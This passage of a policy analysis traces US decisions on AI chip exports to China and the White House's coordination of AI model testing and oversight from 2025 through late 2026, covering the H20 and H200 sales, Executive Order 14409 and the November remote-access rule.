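Commerce promised a replacement rule. That month the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described "multiple competing factions" in the administration with different ideas about the rule. By late July officials at the White House and Commerce were debating whether to write one at all, two industry sources told Semafor (*Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule*, 2025). Without a new rule, Trump would be freer to bargain over chips in trade talks with China, a priority for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

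### The H20 and the 15% payment

Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within Biden's limits on sales to China. The chip is well suited to inference (running a trained model to answer requests). After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, jointly asked the administration to restrict the H20.

Officials had controls ready by early April. Feng and Allyn (2025) report in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* that the White House put them on hold after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. One of their sources said Nvidia had promised new investments in American data centres. Another said that staff losses at BIS had already delayed the process.

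The pause had ended by April 15, when Nvidia said that new limits on H20 exports would cost it $5.5 billion. Commerce confirmed that the limits also covered AMD's MI308 chip (Nellis and Freifeld, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*). Companies now needed a licence to sell either chip to China. Commerce imposed the requirement, but the White House had been able to stop it a week earlier.

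Huang spent the next three months trying to reverse the decision. He argued that the restrictions would push buyers towards Chinese suppliers, and he found an ally in Sacks, according to Business Standard's *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump*. In July he made his case to Trump and Lutnick. Days later Nvidia announced that the administration had assured it that Commerce would grant licences, according to Quartz's *Jensen Huang walked into the White House*.

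The administration instead said the sales were a concession in a deal under which China would stop restricting rare earth exports, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia's chips to China*. Both accounts could be true, since Huang may have persuaded Trump that allowing H20 sales was a minor concession. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told Semafor that he suspected "some CEOs talked the president into it." Geoffrey Gertz of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said the "tech side" of the administration seemed to be prevailing over officials who wanted a harder line on China.

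Lutnick now had to defend sales that his department had stopped in April. He said China was getting only Nvidia's "fourth-best chip". Kratsios made a similar argument at CSIS, saying the administration would keep the most advanced chips out of China and maintain the controls on chipmaking machines.

In August the administration added a condition that Nvidia and AMD give the government 15% of their revenue from selling the two chips in China. Clinton's 1995 licensing procedure does not provide for such a payment.

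### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

By November officials were discussing the H200, a considerably more powerful Nvidia chip. Although Lutnick had the authority to grant licences, he said on television that Trump would make the final decision and was listening to "lots of different advisers", according to Bloomberg's *Trump Weighing Advanced Nvidia Chip Sales to China, Lutnick Says* (2025).

The options ranged from selling China no AI chips to selling it everything to try to overwhelm Huawei in its home market. A person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that Trump settled on the H200 because he had concluded that Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance (*Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains*, 2025). The person also said officials had taken the views of security hawks into account.

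Trump announced the decision on social media on December 8. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025), the government would take 25%, sales would be limited to "approved customers", and Trump had already told Chinese President Xi Jinping about it. Commerce would vet the customers and settle the details for AMD and Intel, according to Fortune (2025).

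Sacks had backed the plan as a way to weaken Huawei, but within days he doubted that it would work. "They're rejecting our chips," he said in Bloomberg's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). Chinese companies' first orders for the H200 exceeded Nvidia's supply. The obstacle was the Chinese government, which was considering limits on purchases, according to Particle.news' *Trump Administration Opens Review for Potential Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

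Commerce sent the licence applications to State, Energy and Defense for a 30-day review, and a dispute could still reach the president, as under Clinton's order. But Trump had already promised the sales in public, so a department that objected had little reason to expect his support.

In January 2026 the administration adopted a rule formally allowing the sales. Kessler later pressed his staff to approve them faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. BIS was still losing specialists. In January, Lawfare discussed a report that the administration had pushed out two key officials from the bureau's office for information and communications technology.

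Kevin Hassett, the NEC's director, had no visible part in the H20 or H200 decisions. Trump heard the economic arguments from Huang, Sacks and Lutnick. The NSC staff were not prominent either, though Rubio, as acting national security adviser, may have been among the advisers Lutnick mentioned.

### Security review and the legality of the payments

Much of the criticism came from people who had built the earlier controls. Sullivan told The Wire China that strong controls on AI chips "should not be up for negotiation". Pottinger, who had worked for Trump, told Congress that the administration was on the "wrong track" (BusinessWorld, *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*). John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, asked Lutnick for a briefing on the H200 decision (Roy, 2025, *Nvidia H200 Chip Decision Subject of House China Panel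 Inquiry*).

Curlee blames the absence of the NSC's regular meetings of assistant secretaries, which used to reconcile the departments' positions before a decision reached the president. She writes that the meetings never resumed after January 2025 and argues that, without them, each department follows its own preferences and the president loses options without knowing it. Curlee lost her job in the cuts, and her main examples are tariffs, Venezuela and the war with Iran rather than chips.

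The chip decisions only partly support her argument. In about three months, the administration planned to restrict the H20, paused the plan, required a licence and then promised to grant licences. Both reversals in Nvidia's favour followed an event or meeting that Huang attended. The H200 decision took weeks, and officials considered the security objections. But the departments reviewed individual sales after Trump had announced the outcome, which limited what the review could change.

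The 15% payment also raised legal doubts. Under the Constitution, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo rather than on the exporter's use of the harbour. A share of revenue likewise depends on the value of the sale. The 2018 export control law also bars the government from charging a fee for considering a licence application. The government could answer that Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay, so the money is neither a tax nor a fee. The two companies were best placed to sue, but they had little reason to challenge an arrangement that let them back into the Chinese market.

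### The administration's case

Sacks argued that the larger danger was a world that ran on Chinese chips. Newswav's *Trump sparks backlash over decision to permit advanced U.S. AI chip sales* quotes him as saying that if Huawei's chips were everywhere in five years, "that means we lost". Selling American chips in China, he argued, would take customers from Huawei and reduce its incentive to catch up. In 2022, Treasury officials had made a similar case for keeping China dependent, and Biden had rejected it. Kratsios drew on his experience in Trump's first term, when he tried to persuade foreign ministers to replace Huawei's telecoms equipment but the United States had no complete package to offer them.

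Stewart Baker, a former senior official at the National Security Agency, called the argument for selling to China "a delusion". Sacks himself said China was rejecting the H200, which also weakens the argument, because the chips cannot make China dependent if Beijing keeps them out. Ball thought the strategy reasonable but incomplete. He wanted the government to decide how much better than China's best chip an exported chip could be and how many China could buy, so that companies would know what to expect. He also wanted it to tighten the controls on chipmaking machines at the same time.

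The administration also defended the smaller NSC as a way to act faster. Officials told Axios that proposals used to go through three levels of committee before they reached Cabinet secretaries. Trump instead decided first and the secretaries carried out his decision, as when he called for an end to sanctions on Syria and four of them told their deputies to follow his orders. One official said the old process was useful only when secretaries were fighting each other, and that Trump's secretaries got along.

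This system depends on how well each secretary delegates. Ball's interviewer raised reports that Lutnick personally approved every Commerce contract above $100,000, which left more than 200 waiting at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration alone. Ball agreed that a micromanaging secretary could easily create bottlenecks under the new model.

Sacks stopped working on day-to-day policy in early 2026. His influence on chip sales had come from his access to Trump, since his post gave him no legal authority over exports. Lutnick and Kessler still had that authority.

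## Frontier models and the fight over the chip rule, April to December 2026

In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic limited the release of a new model, Mythos, because the model could quickly find and exploit flaws in widely used software. Some of the flaws were decades old, and only a handful of partner companies got access, according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026). The administration had spent the previous year arguing over which chips to export. It now also had to decide who would test AI models and whether companies would need permission to release them.

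Commerce was already testing models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, which had completed 40 evaluations by early May. That week CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. But it was small, with about 30 staff and $30 million in funding since 2024, according to the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that CAISI's experts did not necessarily have access to classified information.

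### Hassett's proposal and the cancelled signing

On May 6, NEC director Kevin Hassett told Fox Business that officials were studying an executive order on new AI models. Companies would release them, he said, "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a drug before anyone can sell it, so Hassett was describing a licensing system. He also praised Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose White House office coordinates cybersecurity policy.

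The same day, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles wrote on X that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" on AI and cybersecurity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026). Kahn read this as a rebuke to Hassett.

Over the following weeks, officials drafted an order that was much milder than the one Hassett had described. Developers could choose to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before release, and a clause ruled out mandatory licensing. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, would run classified tests. Commerce wanted to keep leading the testing, but the intelligence agencies wanted to take over that role.

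James Görgen, a Brazilian government adviser, argued in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (2026) that the biggest departure from the FDA model was choosing the NSA to run the tests. He wrote that the FDA publishes its evaluations and that companies can challenge its decisions in court. Intelligence agencies keep their findings secret by default and answer mainly to congressional committees. But the NSA had the expertise in cyberattacks and the classified information that CAISI lacked.

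Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led much of the response to Mythos, although his department had no formal responsibility for testing AI. *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) cites a Politico report that Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect critical infrastructure and the financial system.

Trump invited technology executives to watch him sign the order on May 21. David Sacks, who had left his post as AI adviser in March, attended a briefing earlier that week and reportedly said he would not oppose the testing plan. Then he, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg each called Trump in the day before the ceremony. Sacks warned that voluntary tests would amount to a licensing system, and that a later administration could easily make them compulsory. Trump called off the signing while some of the executives were on their way, saying he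 did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

Frazier says neither Bessent nor Cairncross knew beforehand, and calls this way of making policy "Governance by Phone Call". A year earlier, the White House had paused the H20 chip controls after Nvidia's chief executive attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago. In both cases, someone outside the process persuaded the White House to stop a measure that officials had spent weeks or months working on.

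### The order of June 2

Trump signed a lighter version twelve days later. The main change cut early government access from 90 days to 30, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The 30 days end when the model is released to "other trusted partners", which may be well before its public release.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, divides the work as follows:

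| Body | Part in the June order |
|---|---|
| Treasury | Sets up a clearinghouse for software flaws; helps design the tests and the voluntary framework |
| NSA | Helps design both; its director decides which models the framework covers |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Helps design both; issues security directives to civilian agencies |
| National Cyber Director | Advises on all of the above |
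| President's science assistant, who also heads OSTP | Advises on the tests, the framework and which models it covers |
| Commerce, through its standards institute | Advises on the tests and the framework |
| National security adviser | Advises on the directives to civilian agencies |
| NEC | None |

The NEC's director had been the first to publicly propose such an order, but his office had no role in it. Commerce, which had been testing models for two years, could advise on the tests but had no named role in deciding which models they covered. The national security adviser's role was even narrower, although the order concerned national security. The NSA and CISA, which are not part of the NSC staff, gained the most of the security agencies.

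The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) defended the order as a partnership with industry, contrasted it with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach", and repeated Wiles's phrase about winners and losers.

### Commerce's export controls on Anthropic

The clause against mandatory licensing only stopped anyone from using the order's section on model testing to create a licence requirement. Another clause left every department's existing legal powers intact, including Commerce's power over exports.

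Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used that power within days. He signed a letter imposing export controls on Anthropic, and the confrontation that followed led to the takedown of the company's Fable and Mythos models, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. The controls amounted to a licensing regime that could later extend to other developers. Sacks had feared that the testing order would produce such a regime, but Lutnick created one without using the order.

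The episode restored Lutnick's standing. People familiar with the matter told Axios that he had been out of favour because he strayed from the administration's message on television and did not understand his department's jurisdiction well. In mid-June he led talks at the G7 summit about wider access to advanced models, while CAISI's director, Chris Fall, held technical meetings in Washington.

Axios also named the other officials with the most influence over AI at that point. Banks and infrastructure companies trusted Bessent, and Amazon took him its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models. Wiles did not usually handle AI day to day, but she took up Bessent's worries about Mythos and helped reopen contact with Anthropic. Ryan Baasch of the NEC carried on the work of Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser who was about to leave. Baasch had worked with them to persuade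 Congress to override state AI laws. The NEC therefore still had some influence on AI legislation, but through an aide associated with Sacks, who opposed the kind of system Hassett had described. The list included nobody from OSTP or the NSC staff.

Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in the response to AI, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. White House spokesperson Liz Huston said the two were working closely together.

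Congress created Cairncross's office in 2021 to prevent this sort of dispute. Frazier argues that the office has never had enough authority and, as two earlier critics wrote, depends on the president's confidence in its director. The NEC has the same weakness. Frazier wants Congress to pass a law giving the cyber director "primary responsibility" for national cyber strategy, as it did for the US Trade Representative on trade. That might have settled the argument with Bessent, but Trump could still have cancelled the May signing because the director would still have worked for him.

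### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump did not fill Sacks's old role until early October, when he gave it to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence since August. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Clayton would lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. Under Clinton's 1993 order, the NEC is responsible for coordinating economic policy.

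On October 4 Trump announced that Clayton would also lead a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The name came from a September 29 order in which Trump replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026)). The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission is a co-chair, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office and previously worked in Silicon Valley, is also a co-chair. The members include Vice President JD Vance, Bessent, the defence secretary and Sacks.

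The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due on February 1, 2027. Trump said the members would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

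None of the members Ruberry names runs the NEC, OSTP or the NSC staff. Ruberry's list is incomplete, so the three offices may have seats, but none leads the work. But a White House official said Clayton had worked closely with the NSC in his AI role, as Isenstadt and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*.

The force partly resembles the Technology Competitiveness Council that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed in 2021. Both put economic and security officials in one group. However, the commission wanted a lasting council led by a full-time assistant to the president, while Trump chose a temporary group led by an official who was already running the intelligence agencies.

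Its members also disagreed about the basic policy. Bessent and Wiles had encouraged some government oversight, while Sacks and Emil Michael of the Pentagon worried that it would slow development or protect the largest companies from competition, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). By then Commerce was managing the voluntary model reviews and had reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In May, Görgen had expected the intelligence agencies to push Commerce aside, but the department still had a central role in October.

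Kupor told Curi that the worst course would be to write rules based on "a static set of knowledge", because rigid legislation could become obsolete immediately and have unintended effects. He and other officials preferred outside audits and direct reports to company boards, which they believed carry serious consequences under securities law. He also suggested that the government might divide AI regulation among several agencies.

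His argument is strong against technical limits written into law. BIS had to replace its 2022 chip thresholds after a year because Nvidia designed around them. The argument is weaker against rules on who decides, because a law that named one agency to test models, or required it to publish its reasons, would not become obsolete when a better model appeared. Most of Frazier's and Görgen's criticisms concern that kind of rule.

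### A new chief of staff

On November 6, days after Republicans lost control of Congress in the midterm elections, Trump announced that Stephen Miller would replace Wiles as chief of staff the following Monday. Wiles moved to Trump's political operation, according to *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles* (Whisnant, 2026).

The change removed the person who had been coordinating AI policy. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*, published in December, called Wiles the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for the previous eight months and credited her with orchestrating the departments involved. Axios had described a smaller role in June. She may have taken on more over the summer, or managed the departments without handling the details herself. Coordination had depended on a chief of staff, who can get the attention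 of any Cabinet secretary, and no executive order had made it part of her job.

Cairncross lost his post less than two weeks after Miller took over. Miller had reportedly pushed for his removal, arguing that he lacked the credentials (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*). Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as the permanent replacement. Clayton, who also runs the intelligence agencies and the Super Intelligence Force, is acting director until the Senate confirms Davies.

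Sabin (2026), *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*, reports criticism of the turnover from former officials. One said the country had "no cyber leadership team in place", and another expected Clayton's appointment to concentrate more authority in the White House. A senior administration official replied that Clayton would hold the post only until Davies's confirmation and that his three jobs overlapped. The overlap may speed up decisions, but it also means the same person now represents the intelligence agencies and judges disputes between them and everyone else.

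### The remote-access rule

Chinese companies could still get around the export controls by renting time on advanced chips in other countries. On Sunday, November 15, BIS released an interim final rule to close that gap. The rule took effect four days later.

Under the rule's main provision, suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to customers from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A customer is covered if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of these places. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that BIS adopted in 2023, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

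An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, rates about 15,800 on that measure, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. Suppose a data centre in Japan plans to rent 1,000 H100s to the local subsidiary of a Chinese company. Their total is 15.8 million, so the supplier needs a licence. The operator cannot avoid this by splitting the chips evenly between two sites if the sites work as one system. It also cannot avoid it by buying the chips for a Japanese customer and switching them to the Chinese one later, because the rule covers changes of use.

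Other provisions reach further:

- Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or risk future export restrictions.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, because BIS sees a risk that buyers there will divert them. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt, but exporters must report the sales.
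- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that a chip designed by an unapproved company falls outside the controls.
- Most of Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had stopped enforcing in May 2025, formally disappears, along with its control on model weights.

Companies have until January 19, 2027, to comment. Morrison Foerster lists the 12 million limit and the method for adding up linked sites as key issues they should consider addressing. The firm also calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable".

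### Who wrote the rule

In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security described the text of its own rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the NSC.

The rule followed a public quarrel between Bessent and Lutnick. Bessent had criticised Commerce as too lenient on chip exports to China, saying other officials had pushed for restrictions but "Commerce has the pen". According to a Washington Post report, *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026), Trump had earlier told Lutnick to pursue restrictions on Nvidia's chips, but Lutnick resisted because he thought they would start a trade war with China. Bessent and Lutnick had been rivals since the presidential transition, when both wanted to be Treasury secretary.

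Pressure on Lutnick grew in November, when a scandal forced out Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Members of Congress asked why Commerce had not restricted chip exports sooner. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the administration's first policy response to the scandal.

Chris McGuire, who had worked on the 2022 controls for Biden's NSC staff, told Waldvogel and colleagues that the wording suggested Commerce had been "dragged kicking and screaming over the finish line". McGuire has long favoured strict controls and had reason to welcome a defeat for Lutnick, but the circumstances support his reading. An agency normally presents a rule as its own work. Lutnick was also about to leave for trade talks in China, where he could benefit if Beijing blamed someone else. But the rest of the announcement defends the rule's purpose, so Commerce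 was distancing itself from the decision more than from the policy.

Bessent's public campaign for tougher limits is good evidence that the Treasury pushed for the rule, although Treasury officials had argued for narrower controls in 2022. The evidence that the NSC led the effort is much weaker. The council does not draft regulations, so the phrase probably refers to its staff. Waldvogel and colleagues do not mention any NSC official who argued for the rule or defended it. The NSC's name may have served mainly to show that the order came from the White House.

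The word "written" may overstate what the other two bodies did. The rule amends BIS's regulations in detail, using the bureau's classifications and its measure of chip performance, and Treasury officials probably could not have done that without help from BIS. Most likely, Bessent won the argument at the White House, which then ordered a reluctant Commerce to issue the rule. This was a sharp change from 2025, when, by Dean Ball's account, the White House generally left chip rules to Commerce. But Commerce still has to carry out the rule. BIS will read the comments, decide the licence applications and investigate violations, which gives Lutnick's department many chances to make the rule stricter or looser in practice.

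Trump did not fully back either man. The day after the release, he told reporters that he understood "both sides", describing one view as that the United States should not insult China and the other as "do what you have to do". He said he would make a decision, although BIS had already issued the rule. White House spokesperson Matthew Middleton defended the rule more firmly, saying it would direct advanced chips to American AI companies instead of "Chinese shell companies".

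Bessent and Trump also disagreed about who should run Nvidia. Bessent said the board should choose an outsider, while Trump said that bringing Huang back "certainly isn't a bad idea". NPR reported in November that Nvidia had reinstated Huang on November 23 and that Trump had claimed credit. Hassett's council exists to settle differences among the president's economic advisers, but he does not appear in Waldvogel and colleagues' account of the fight between two of those advisers.
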